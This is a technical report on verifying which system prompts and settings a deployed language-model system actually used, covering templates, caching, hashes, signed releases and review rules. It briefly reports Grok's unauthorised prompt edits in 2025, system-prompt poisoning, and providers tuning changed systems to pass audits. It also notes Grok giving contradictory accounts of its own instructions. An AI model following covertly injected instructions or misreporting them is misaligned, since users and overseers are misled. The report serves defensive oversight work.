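# Verifying which prompts and configuration a deployed AI system actually ran

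## What a deployed AI system is told, and what there is to verify

When a user sends a question to a chatbot or customer-service agent built on a large language model, the organisation that runs the system (the operator) puts its own instructions in front of the question. These instructions, called the system prompt, set the assistant's role, what it may promise and what it must refuse. The model also receives other text, such as database records, tool descriptions, earlier messages and passages from documents. The user normally sees none of this. Verifying what a deployed system ran means establishing which instructions and settings were in force when it produced a particular answer.

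Operators rely on system prompts because an edit changes a model's behaviour immediately, without retraining. According to a Greek news report, in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a hobbyist in Iceland got the most popular chatbots to reveal their system prompts, which ranged from 2,300 to 27,000 words. The ease of editing is also a risk. In February and May 2025, the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was changed without approval.

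The prompt text is only part of what shapes an answer. In this report, "configuration" means the rest: the model version, the sampling settings that govern how the model picks each word, the available tools, the filters, the routing rules and the switches that turn features on and off.

### How a request becomes a rendered prompt

Take an invented airline with a refund assistant on its website. Staff write and review a prompt template, which reads:

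> You are the airline's refund assistant. You may refund a booking if the customer applies within REFUND_DAYS days of the flight.
>
> (Only if VOUCHER_FIRST is on:) Offer a travel voucher before you mention a cash refund.

REFUND_DAYS is a variable. For each booking, the software looks up the number in a database of fare rules and writes it, say 30, into the sentence. VOUCHER_FIRST is a feature flag, a switch that staff can turn on for some or all customers without editing the template.

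A passenger now asks whether she can get a refund for Tuesday's flight. The software loads the template, fills in the number and checks the flag. *Prompt Orchestration Markup Language* (2025), which presents a language for writing prompts, describes these last two operations in general terms. The template engine replaces placeholders at run time with values from documents or table records, and it keeps or drops whole sections depending on a condition. One flag allows two possible texts, and ten independent flags allow 1,024, not counting differences in the values filled in. Reviewers read the template, but hardly anyone reads all the texts it can produce.

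Real support prompts look much like this one. The example in OpenAI's *Migrate from prompt objects* has two variables, the customer's name and the issue. OpenAI has stored such templates for customers as numbered objects on its platform, but it plans to shut that service down on 30 November 2026 and tells customers to keep prompts in their own code.

The software also gives the model a short description of each tool the assistant can use, such as one for looking up bookings or issuing payments. The description includes the tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it takes. The model processes these descriptions like the rest of its input, so changing one can change what the assistant does even if the system prompt stays the same.

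Then the software adds the conversation so far, with a role attached to each message. According to OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, "developer" messages come from the application and take priority over "user" messages, while the "assistant" role marks what the model wrote earlier. An operator can also send its instructions in a separate field, but these apply only to the current request. They are not carried over when the operator continues a conversation by pointing to the previous response. The tenth answer in a conversation may therefore have run under different instructions from the first, and the visible exchange would not show it. A commenter in *Conversation api with changing system prompt*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, warns that automatic truncation can also remove the first instruction message from a conversation that has grown too long. This is one user's warning rather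 than documentation, but reviewing the template would not reveal such a failure.

At request time, the software also searches a collection of documents, here perhaps the airline's conditions of carriage, and pastes the best matches into the prompt. This retrieved text can contain its own instructions, as can the output of tools.

Finally, the software attaches the settings. OpenAI advises operators to pin production systems to a dated snapshot of a model, since snapshots within the same family can give different results. It also suggests using feature flags to release a new prompt in stages, so two passengers who ask the same question in the same minute may get answers from different prompts.

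The rendered prompt is the complete text that the model receives for one request. The airline may not have written all of it, or even know everything in it. Requests to hosted models often pass through intermediate software that adds defaults, rewrites prompts or injects policy instructions (Guan, 2026, *AEX*). *AEX*, which proposes a scheme for signing API responses, therefore distinguishes the request that the client can see from the effective request, which the service executes after all the rewriting.

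### Defaults that give way at request time

Cloudflare, a network and hosting company, sells a product called AI Search that answers questions from an operator's own documents. The product's stored default prompt is weak evidence of which prompt ran. According to Cloudflare's *System prompt*, the default applies only if the operator supplies no prompt, the operator can set its own, and a single request can carry a different one. Until the change that Cloudflare's *Reranking and API-based system prompt configuration in AI Search* (2025) announced on 27 October 2025, operators could set system prompts only in the dashboard, where anyone with access could look them up. In Cloudflare's sample code for the new method, the program inserts a tone, such as "friendly", into a template sentence at every call, so no stored file contains the finished prompt.

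To write the final answer, the model receives the user's query, the retrieved passages with their metadata, and the system prompt for that step. If the operator has turned on query rewriting, an earlier model call with its own system prompt rephrases the question for the search. Editing that prompt doesn't change the answering model's instructions, but it can change which passages the model receives. Cloudflare directs operators who want to see the effective system prompt to its AI Gateway logs, which record the inputs and outputs of each model call. Visitors to the operator's website can't open these logs.

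A service's name doesn't identify its configuration either. Cloudflare's *Configuration*, last updated on 24 August 2026, lists the system prompt, the answering model, the rewriting model and the model that ranks search results as editable after an operator creates the service. The only model that stays fixed is the one that turns text into numbers for the search. A customer who tested the service in May may therefore find a different system under the same name and address in October.

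A deployed AI system sometimes returns an answer it generated for an earlier request. Cloudflare's *Similarity cache* describes an option that compares a new question with earlier ones and returns the stored answer if the wording is close enough. At the default threshold, "What's the weather like today?" matches "How's the weather today?". A response header shows whether the answer came from the cache. The service used to keep answers for a fixed 30 days, but Cloudflare's *Control AI Search similarity cache freshness* (June 2026) describes a change that made the default 48 hours and let operators clear the cache on demand. Cloudflare also clears the cache when the documents behind the stored answers change, but it does not say whether editing the system prompt has the same effect. If it does not, an operator who corrects a harmful instruction on Monday and forgets to clear the cache could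 keep serving answers generated under the old instruction until Wednesday.

### Four questions about one answer

"Which prompt did it use?" turns out to be several questions, and the evidence for one may be worthless for the next.

1. What did the operator approve? For the refund assistant this is the template as reviewers accepted it, with the word "may" in its second sentence, plus whatever they decided about the flag and the permitted range of REFUND_DAYS.
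2. What did the operator release? Someone may have edited the live copy after the review, or half the servers may still hold last week's version.
3. What did the software render for this request? Template and release can both be in order while the database returns 3 where it should return 30.
4. What did the model compute on? The model's provider may have added text, cut the conversation short or used another model. In the case of a stored answer the model computed nothing for this passenger, and the honest reply names an earlier request.

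Verifying any of these means checking its provenance (where it came from and who approved it) and its integrity (whether anyone has altered it since). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report, uses "integrity" to cover both: an AI system has integrity if it is free from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its outputs or behaviour. Separating the two helps when assessing evidence, because a text can have one without the other. A draft that an employee copied to the servers by mistake has integrity if every server has preserved it bit for bit, but nobody approved it. If an intruder changes a reviewed template, its provenance is established only for the version before the change.

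Banerjee and Aarne write mainly about poisoned training data and tampered model weights, the numbers that training produces. Weights stay fixed between requests, so an operator can fingerprint them once and compare later. A rendered prompt is new for every request, and its trustworthiness depends on a dozen sources. The 3 in the fare table, for example, determines who gets paid, and quite possibly nobody at the airline considers the fare table part of the prompt.

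### Hashes, signatures, commitments and Merkle trees

Nearly every method for answering the four questions uses the same small stock of cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, and changing any bit of the file changes the value. A toy version numbers the letters from 1 for a to 26 for z and ignores spaces. It starts from zero, and for each letter it multiplies the running number by 31, adds the letter's number and keeps the last three digits. The opening words of the template's second sentence, "You may refund", give 438. If an editor changes "may" to "must", the result is 712. Both calculations reach 854 at the letter m, then differ at every letter after it because each step uses the result of the one before.

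There are only a thousand possible values, so a forger could soon find another wording that gives 438. Operators use functions such as SHA-256, which mixes its input far more thoroughly and produces 256 bits. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Suppose the airline stores the state of VOUCHER_FIRST in a file that contains a single word and nothing else. In hexadecimal, the file's hash begins b5bea41b if the word is "true" and fcbcf165 if it is "false".

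A hash shows that two files differ, but not how much the difference matters. A stray space at the end of a line changes the hash as completely as replacing "may" with "must", which is why schemes like Guan's first convert each request to a standard form. For the refund assistant, missed changes are a worse problem than trivial ones. The template's hash stays the same when the fare table changes from 30 to 3 or when someone flips the flag, because neither is in the template. To catch those changes, the airline has to hash either the rendered prompt or the template together with the variable and the flag.

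A digital signature ties a hash to a signer. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed the file's exact bytes. It does not show that this person had read the file or that any server ever used it.

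A commitment fixes content that its owner wants to keep secret for now. A plain hash is not enough if the content is easy to guess, because anyone who sees b5bea41b can hash the words "true" and "false" and learn the state of the flag. So the airline draws a long random number, hashes it together with the text and publishes only the result. In a later dispute, it reveals the text and the number, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Before then, the published value reveals nothing about the text, and the airline cannot later produce a different text that matches it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, uses a single published value to commit to a provider's model weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule.

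Keeping a separate hash for each file soon becomes unwieldy, since a busy assistant may leave a million records a month. A Merkle tree condenses them all into one value. The software hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. The standard description is in *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which specifies a public log for the certificates that identify websites. Its example is a tree with seven records, d0 to d6. To prove that d3 is among them without showing the verifier the other six, the log supplies three hashes: the hash of d2, the combined hash of d0 and d1, and the combined hash of d4 to d6. The verifier hashes d3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and compares the outcome with the published root. If a single character of d3 had been altered, the two would not match.

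The size of such an inclusion proof grows very slowly, because each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and each level costs one hash. For a log of n records, with n a power of two, the proof takes log₂ n hashes:

- n = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records
- log₂ n = 20 hashes
- 20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

For a log a thousand times larger, with 2³⁰ records, an inclusion proof takes 960 bytes. A related proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged, so the log's keeper has only added records. Laurie and colleagues say this second proof needs at most one hash more than the base-two logarithm of the number of records, rounded up, which comes to 672 bytes for the million-record log. They also warn that a dishonest keeper can show different versions of the log to different readers, which is known as a split view. Use of the technique on the web is still growing. IETF's *Merkle Tree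 Certificates* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, builds inclusion proofs into the certificates themselves.

### Who may alter the instructions, and who wants proof

How useful these tools are depends on whom they must guard against. If a careless employee switches on VOUCHER_FIRST for every passenger instead of the test group, an ordinary change history is enough to find the mistake, because the employee has not forged anything.

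A malicious insider is harder to deal with. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, describes a developer at the company or an employee of its cloud provider who uses privileged access to change configuration files or the model itself. Such a person may also be able to edit the records. According to *System Prompt Poisoning* (2025), an outsider can tamper with the prompt by exploiting flaws in the application's software, intercepting traffic between the application and the model, or distributing software packages that already contain a bad prompt. Banerjee and Aarne consider hostile states the most likely attackers of AI systems. Among insiders, they single out executives, who often have the authority to override security controls and can influence the internal reviews meant to check them.

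The last suspect is the operator itself, or the company that runs the model on its behalf. The motive may be money. Song lists substitutions that save a provider computation, among them a cheaper system prompt, a smaller model, a shortened conversation and a cached answer to a similar request. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) adds deliberate manipulation, in which a provider alters answers to steer a client's decisions. The airline saves cash each time a passenger accepts a voucher, and it may prefer not to say that its assistant was told to offer the voucher first.

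A verifier is anyone who wants evidence of what ran, whether the operator's own staff after a complaint, a customer, an auditor or a member of the public. Verifiers differ greatly in what they can see. The staff can read the template, the fare table and the logs, while an auditor can see what a contract or a law opens up. The passenger has only her side of the conversation and the answer. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) develops a test for outsiders like her, assuming that the provider controls the entire serving system and the client sees only the returned text and some standard metadata.

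Suppose the airline logs every rendered prompt, hashes it and signs the hash. This record is close to ideal for an engineer who wants to know why a passenger got a strange answer on Tuesday. She trusts the logging code, which her own team wrote, and finds the 3 in the prompt within minutes. But the record would not prove to the passenger, who suspects that VOUCHER_FIRST was on, that it was off. The airline holds the signing key, so it could have written the record this morning, left out the voucher sentence, dated it Tuesday and still produced a valid signature. Song dismisses a receipt of this kind as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

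If the airline had published a commitment to its records on Tuesday evening, the passenger would be somewhat better off, because the airline could no longer rewrite the record after her complaint. But the airline could still have recorded a false prompt on Tuesday, since the commitment establishes when the airline made its claim but not whether the claim is true. Guan concedes that his own scheme has a similar limit. It does not prove that no hidden prompt exists, and if the issuer of the signature is malicious, the signature shows only that this issuer signed.

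There is some measured basis for this distrust. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a mid-2024 audit in which Gao and colleagues compared Llama models served by nine commercial providers with the weights Meta had released. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the distribution of answers differed from that of the released weights. The audit is two years old and tested models rather than prompts, and such differences can arise without bad faith. But it shows that customers were getting something other than the reference model and could not tell from any single answer. A clean result is also weak evidence if a provider is determined to pass the test. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a provider that changes its configuration and tunes the new version to answer the expected test questions as the old one did.

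In its dealings with the passenger, the airline is the operator and holds the logs and the keys. If it rents its model from another company, it is also a customer for everything that happens after it sends its request. It then has to accept from its supplier the same kind of signed record that it would not want the passenger to question.

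## Version control, review and approval of prompt changes

To find out which instructions the airline approved, a verifier needs a record of every version of the template and who approved it. Software teams have kept such records of their code for decades, mostly with the version control program Git. An operator that stores its prompts as files can use the same tools, which help an honest company trace its own mistakes. But the records cover only the stored files, and the server that answers passengers may be using a different copy.

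### What a commit, a signature and an approval establish

Saving a change in Git creates a commit, which contains a hash covering every file in the folder, the previous commit's identifier, the author's name, the time and a short message. Git hashes all of this to produce the new commit's identifier, so altering the files or any earlier commit would change that identifier.

The toy hash that gave 438 for "You may refund" and 712 for "You must refund" can show why. Let a commit's identifier be the previous identifier times 31, plus the hash of the text, keeping the last three digits. An employee saves the approved wording, someone changes it to "must", and a colleague changes it back:

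- first commit, "may": 0 × 31 + 438 = 438
- second commit, "must": 438 × 31 + 712 = 14,290, which leaves 290
- third commit, "may" again: 290 × 31 + 438 = 9,428, which leaves 428

The first and third commits contain the same text but have different identifiers. If the airline later deletes the middle commit to hide the episode, it has to recompute the last commit's identifier, which becomes 438 × 31 + 438 = 14,016, or 016. Anyone who wrote down 428 at the time can tell that the history has changed, but a verifier seeing the files for the first time can't.

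The name and time in a commit prove little by themselves. Git takes the name from a setting on the author's computer, which can be changed to any name, and the time from that computer's clock. A signed commit is better evidence of who made the change, but someone who stole the author's private key could sign commits as the author. When an employee makes a commit on GitHub's website, GitHub signs it with its own key, so the commit is only as trustworthy as the employee's login.

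Operators usually release from one agreed line of commits, or branch. If they protect that branch, the hosting service refuses any update that breaks their rules, whatever the settings on an employee's laptop. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software between its author and its users, includes a set of such rules called the source track. SLSA's *Source* divides the track into four levels. Level 1 requires version control. At Level 2, the operator keeps the full history, and the hosting service issues a statement of who made each change and when. Level 2 also requires that the branch move only to commits that descend from the current one, which would block the airline's deletion. At Level 3, the service also enforces the operator's own rules and records that it did so. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on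 a protected branch.

Under the two-person rule, the reviewer must look again if the author changes even one word after approval, and approval for one branch does not carry over to another. The service must also show the reviewer a readable comparison of the old and new text.

According to an April post (SLSA, 2025), the SLSA community had put off requiring a second reviewer because members could not agree on whether to include the rule. The community returned to it because it considers a second reviewer the strongest control against many kinds of tampering with source files. Companies often adopt the rule early, but small projects can find it very difficult. The community therefore made it the highest of four levels, since a project with a single maintainer can reach the other three much more easily.

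The approval record lets others rely on all this without watching it happen. In SLSA, the record is a short summary that a customer's software can read automatically. It names the repository (the stored files and their history), the commit, the time of the check and the level reached. The service is only required to provide the summary to people who may see the commit itself, so the airline's passenger is not entitled to it. The specification defines Level 4, but its list of levels that a summary can state ends at Level 3. An operator that requires two reviewers would therefore have to say so with a label that it defines itself.

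A prompt template can have a validly signed commit, a completed review and a recorded approval, and comply with every branch rule, even if no server has ever loaded it. Linking these records to the running system requires build provenance, a signed statement of which source files and process produced a release.

### How changes escape review

Administrators can often bypass review rules. SLSA gives the example of a GitHub administrator who pushes a change without review even though branch protection is on. The remedy is to apply the rule to administrators too, or set it for the whole organisation, and to require review before anyone changes the rules. This still leaves someone in control of the organisation's account. The CD Foundation, an industry group for software delivery, warns that a person with access to the code, the release process and the audit trail can subvert the process undetected.

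Under SLSA, if someone adds a commit while a rule is off, the operator can claim the rule's protection only from a later commit onwards. The specification also doesn't cover anything added before the operator adopted it. A bad sentence that slipped into the refund template last year would stay there after the airline moved to Level 4, until somebody happened to read it.

Emergencies can also lead people to bypass review. Suppose that at three in the morning the airline's assistant starts promising refunds on every flight, and only one engineer is awake. SLSA lets operators exempt approved automation from two-person review, but it has no exemption for emergencies. Even restoring yesterday's wording takes a second person, because the branch's history can't be rewritten and undoing a change requires a new commit. The airline can prepare for this by letting the engineer switch production back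 to an earlier release that two people have already reviewed. If she edits the live prompt instead, the refund promises stop within a minute, but the repository no longer matches the live prompt, and the next routine release may bring the bad wording back.

SLSA intends the exemption for automation to cover programs that no single person can influence, such as a bot that copies files from one repository to another. But if an airline exempts a bot that imports text from an editor its marketing staff prefer, anyone who can type in that editor can write to the protected branch, even if the bot's code has no flaws.

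Prompts in a database or a prompt-management tool may never enter the repository. In that case the commit identifier covers only the code that fetches the prompt, so an employee can rewrite every instruction without changing the identifier. Such tools often number their versions, which helps staff find out what changed, but a verifier also needs to know whether the tool can block a change that only one person has approved. Following OpenAI's advice to keep prompts in the operator's own code also brings them back under branch protection.

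With feature flags, a prompt change can take effect long after it was approved. Two reviewers may have accepted the sentence about vouchers in March, when VOUCHER_FIRST was off for everyone. An employee who turns it on in June changes the assistant's behaviour for every passenger without creating a commit. The airline could keep the state of each flag in a reviewed file, but it would then lose much of the speed it wanted from flags.

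### Tests before a merge and what they miss

Even when a prompt change goes through review, reviewers may approve wording whose effect they can't predict, because they can't tell what a model will do with a prompt just by reading it. Operators can therefore configure the hosting service to block a merge, the step that adds a change to the protected branch, until the new prompt passes a set of tests.

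The cheapest tests to run don't use the model. A program fills in the prompt template for each combination of flags, rejects values outside an agreed range and shows the finished texts to the reviewer. If the test used the live fare table and the range had a sensible minimum, it would catch a refund period wrongly set to 3 days, but not if the error entered the table the week after the test. More expensive tests put the same questions to the model under the old and new prompts and compare the scores.

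Careful testing can still miss a decline in quality caused by a prompt change. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to the system prompt of its programming assistant, Claude Code, that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Staff tested the line for several weeks and saw no decline in the evaluations they had chosen, and Anthropic released it on 16 April 2026. After users complained about quality, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

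Small declines are hard to see even with the right test. Take invented numbers: a model solves 80% of tasks under the old prompt and 77% under the new one. With 200 separate tasks for each prompt, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 200) ≈ 0.041

or about 4 percentage points, more than the drop itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the testers would need about 2,900 tasks per prompt. Using the same tasks for both prompts reduces the number, but few operators will run thousands of tasks for every edited sentence.

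Anthropic also describes a fault that changed what the model received without any edit to the system prompt. On 26 March 2026 it released code that was supposed to remove the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made the code remove it again at every later turn of the session. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal only, made the fault harder to reproduce, and staff took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

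Anthropic has since said that it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to this system prompt. It also promised to release changes gradually if they might reduce the model's performance, and to have more of its staff use exactly the version that the public gets. These measures should catch more accidents. They are less useful against someone who wants a change to go unnoticed, because that person can write an instruction that applies only to a subject the tests don't cover.

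### The changes to Grok's prompt in February and May 2025

In February 2025, users of the social network X noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt telling the chatbot to ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin attributed the change to an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He said the employee pushed the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He also said that xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved.

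He also said that the system was working as it should. That was true to the extent that xAI let users see the prompt and they found the line. But nobody at xAI had stopped the change before release, and it was already affecting answers when users found it. The wording of the change is reasonably certain because the company's admission matched what users read in the prompt. The public had only xAI's word for the employee's identity and motive, and for the claim that Musk was not involved in the decision.

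The second change came on Wednesday 14 May. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how, for several hours that day, Grok made irrelevant remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa when users on X asked about topics such as baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Newsday (2025) reports that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer on the same theme. By Thursday Grok had apparently stopped, and the replies had disappeared from X. Neither xAI nor X answered the reporters' emails.

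xAI published its account late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change. VentureBeat reproduces it in full. At about 3:15 AM PST on 14 May, somebody made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did this had circumvented xAI's existing review process for prompt changes. Even the time leaves some doubt, since California was on daylight time in May: read literally, "PST" means 11:15 UTC, while 3:15 on a Californian clock was 10:15 UTC.

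Outsiders could confirm what Grok did. Besides Golbeck's test, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the broadcaster CNBC reproduced the answers. Golbeck inferred that someone had hard-coded the response, because a chatbot's answers normally vary and these made nearly identical points. She could not see the instruction, and xAI did not publish it. The company also did not name the person, explain how they got around the review or say whether they faced any consequences.

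Grok's own statements were a poor substitute for the text of the change. When CNBC asked whether it had instructions to promote the claim, it said no. Elsewhere it quoted an instruction to accept the claim as real and to mention it even in reply to unrelated questions. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* quotes the instruction but warns that language models make things up. The article also reports that Grok later cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and that xAI blamed this on the same unauthorised change. Without the text of the change, nobody outside the company could check whether it explained both episodes.

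Golbeck suspected that the author had made a mistake and that the response appeared far more often than intended. If she is right, people discovered the change because of that mistake. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and let the public comment on every change, add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It began publishing at once, and reporters could read the prompts that Thursday. By July 2025 the public repository showed individual edits as separate commits, some of which Willison recorded on his blog. For the other two remedies there is much less to go on. xAI did not describe the new checks, and it gave neither the size of the monitoring team nor a target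 for its response time. A public commit shows that the wording changed. It does not, by itself, show that a second employee approved the new wording before users received it, which was the failure in May.

### Whether current standards would have stopped them

SLSA (2025) announced the source track in November 2025, after both incidents, as part of version 1.2 of the specification. The table applies the track's levels to the two changes, assuming xAI's account of each is true.

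| Requirement | February: an employee pushes a change without asking | May: someone gets around an existing review |
|---|---|---|
| Full history with a record of each change (Level 2) | Identifies the employee but lets the change through | Identifies the account used, if the edit went through the repository |
| Enforcement of the operator's own rules (Level 3) | Stops the change only if xAI had a rule requiring approval | Leaves a gap in the record if someone switched the rule off |
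| Two trusted people for each change (Level 4) | Stops the change if the live prompt came from the repository | Stops the change unless an administrator was exempt or the edit happened elsewhere |

The February incident, which involved a conspicuous instruction to ignore criticism of two named men, is the easier case. It resembles an attack listed as an example in the SLSA specification, in which a contractor for the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap pushed a commit that redirected money to himself. According to the specification, a second person could have caught that change. A second person could also have caught the February instruction.

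xAI's account of the May incident fits at least three meanings of "circumvented", so an outsider can't tell whether the promised checks address what actually happened. An administrator may have used an exemption, in which case applying the rule to administrators would have been enough. Someone may have edited the live copy directly, which no rule on the repository would have stopped. Or a colleague may have approved the change without reading it, in which case even Level 4 would have recorded a proper review.

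The US standards institute NIST gives similar but less detailed advice. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, advise developers to store all code, including configuration kept as code, where only authorised people and tools can access it. They also recommend continuously monitoring the integrity of model weights and configuration parameters. They mention authorisation by several people only as one of several possible protections for model weights. They let each organisation decide whether a person, a tool or both should review code.

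This guidance would have helped in Grok's case only if the employees concerned had no authority to edit the prompt, and in February the employee apparently had it. Its scope is also a poor fit, because Booth and colleagues include building a model into other software but exclude deploying and operating AI systems, and editing a running chatbot's prompt falls somewhere between the two. They recommend new tests after retraining or when developers add data sources, which doesn't cover changes to the system prompt, although Anthropic's 100-word limit shows that these can affect quality too. They describe the document as a starting point rather than a checklist, so an operator could follow it in good faith and still let one person change the live prompt.

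Banerjee and Aarne point out that a report by the research organisation RAND offers a framework for defending model weights against theft, but no comparable framework defines security levels for the integrity of AI systems.

### When an approver is compromised or management orders the change

Two-person review assumes that at least one of the two will object to a bad change. An attacker who has taken over both accounts can satisfy the rule, as can two employees who collude. A project can also trust the wrong person. In the attack on the compression software xz, a malicious contributor gained extra privileges through social engineering. An early draft of SLSA mentions this attack as a threat that the specification might still have to address.

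Management doesn't need any such trick to get a harmful change approved. Suppose the airline's commercial director decides that the assistant should offer every passenger a voucher and mention cash refunds only to those who insist. A product manager writes the instruction, a colleague confirms that it matches the director's request, and both sign. The tests pass because the assistant does what the airline wants. The change meets the Level 4 requirements, but passengers are worse off than they would have been under Grok's February prompt, where xAI at least agreed that the instruction was wrong.

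This follows from SLSA's definition of source integrity, which requires that the files represent their producer's intent, went through the expected process and did not change afterwards. The director's sentence meets that definition. SLSA states that it does not address organisations that deliberately produce malicious software, and that it offers no solution at all when their software is closed-source. Its list of threats describes whether to trust a producer as "a judgement call with no straightforward answer", and suggests considering, among other things, whether the producer has enough to lose, legally or in reputation, to be deterred.

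xAI blamed an employee for both of its incidents, and the public evidence neither supports nor contradicts this. The process would have looked different if an executive had ordered the changes, because then nobody would have had to circumvent anything. A customer who learns that an operator reviews every prompt change can conclude that a lone employee will find it harder to slip something in. The customer learns nothing about whether the approved instructions serve the people who use the system.

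If a court or regulator later obtains the airline's repository, it can read who wrote the voucher sentence, who approved it and when. That gives the airline a reason to alter the records first. It controls the repository, the review rules and the audit trail, so it can delete the commit, recompute the later ones and hand over a history in which every identifier is consistent. In the toy example, the investigator would receive 016 and have no reason to suspect a change unless someone outside the airline had recorded 428.

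## Linking approved files to the release in production

An ordinary release process can create the outside record of commit 428 that an investigator would need. When the airline puts a new version of its assistant into service, a build program packages the files from the repository and issues a signed statement of which commit it used. If a hosting company signs that statement and someone outside the airline keeps a copy, any history ending in 016 that the airline hands over will contradict it. More routinely, the airline's own servers can use the statement to refuse any release that doesn't match the reviewed files.

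### From the repository to a signed release

A release of the refund assistant goes through these steps:

1. The build program fetches one commit from the protected branch.
2. It hashes every file that shapes the assistant's answers and lists the names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It adds signed build provenance, which names the repository, the commit and the build process.
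5. Before a server starts the release, a program called a deployment gate checks all of this and refuses the release if anything fails.

With the toy hash and each file cut down to a few words, the manifest might read:

```
prompt.txt   438   (You may refund)
tools.txt    877   (issue payment)
model.txt    441   (May snapshot)
flags.txt    043   (false)
```

The last file holds the starting value of VOUCHER_FIRST. To get one hash for the whole manifest, the program can chain the entries in the same way as the toy commits:

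- 0 × 31 + 438 = 438
- 438 × 31 + 877 = 14,455, which leaves 455
- 455 × 31 + 441 = 14,546, which leaves 546
- 546 × 31 + 43 = 16,969, which leaves 969

The signature covers 969 and, through it, all four files. The model entry can't verify which weights the supplier runs, because the airline rents its model and can hash only the name of the snapshot it requests.

The value of the provenance depends on who could have forged it. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero. At Level 1, provenance exists but is trivial to forge, so it mainly catches mistakes, such as a build from a commit missing from the official repository. At Level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance, which protects the release against tampering after the build. Level 3 adds protection against tampering during the build, including by insiders. It requires the platform to prevent builds from influencing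 one another and to keep the signing key out of reach of customer-defined steps.

That last requirement matters even for prompts, which need little compiling, because the build script could replace a sentence in the template while copying the file. If the script can also reach the key, it can sign false provenance to hide the replacement. At Level 3 the script can still make the replacement, but the provenance points to the source that contains the script, where a reviewer can find the code responsible. According to SLSA, Level 3 usually requires significant changes to existing build platforms, so an operator would normally rent one that already meets it. A 2026 draft of the specification adds a separate track for detecting tampering with the build environment.

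Most tools write provenance in a format from in-toto, an open-source project for signed statements about software. The core of the format is a statement that links a subject (a named file and its hash) to a predicate (what the signer asserts about that file). For the refund assistant, the subject is the manifest with hash 969, and the predicate is the claim that a particular platform built it from commit 428. An outer layer called the envelope holds the signature, and a bundle can group several statements. The format is intended for automated policy engines such as the airline's gate.

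Operators can automate this with GitHub's *actions/attest*, a ready-made build step. It produces an in-toto statement about any named file and signs it with a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Sigstore ties the signature to the identity of the build workflow, so the airline has no long-lived key for an employee to copy. The airline still has to protect the workflow and the accounts that can change it.

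### What the gate refuses

The gate recomputes each file's hash, compares it with the manifest and checks the signature. It should also check who signed, because otherwise anyone able to produce a valid signature could get a release accepted. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the sample command for verifying a signed model requires the user to supply the signer's expected identity.

| Edit | What the gate finds | Result |
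|---|---|---|
| Someone changes "may" to "must" in the packaged template | The file gives 712, the manifest lists 438 | Refused |
| The same person also corrects the manifest | The manifest gives 703, the signature covers 969 | Refused |
| An employee signs the altered release with her own key | A valid signature from the wrong signer | Refused if the gate checks identity |
| An employee builds from an unreviewed branch | Genuine provenance that names this branch | Refused if the gate checks the branch |
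| An employee puts last year's release back into service | Genuine files, signature and provenance | Accepted unless the gate has a list of withdrawn releases |
| Two colleagues approve the director's voucher sentence | Genuine files, signature and provenance | Accepted |
| The fare table changes from 30 days to 3 | Nothing, because the table is not in the release | Accepted |

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that can approve, reject or quarantine a release. It quarantines a release when evidence is missing, and records what someone must supply before the release goes ahead. They designed it mainly for third-party models and software packages, where missing provenance is common and may be innocent. The paper sets out how to evaluate the gate but reports no results. Quarantine seems less useful for an airline's own prompts, since a missing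 signature on an in-house file means that somebody bypassed the build.

### Formats for models, and the missing one for prompts

Model files have had a common signing format since June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that contains a list of the hashes of every file in a model package and a single signature covering the list. The package can include weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments that a model processes. The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, and works with Sigstore or with a company's existing keys. HiddenLayer, a security firm that helped develop it, says NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

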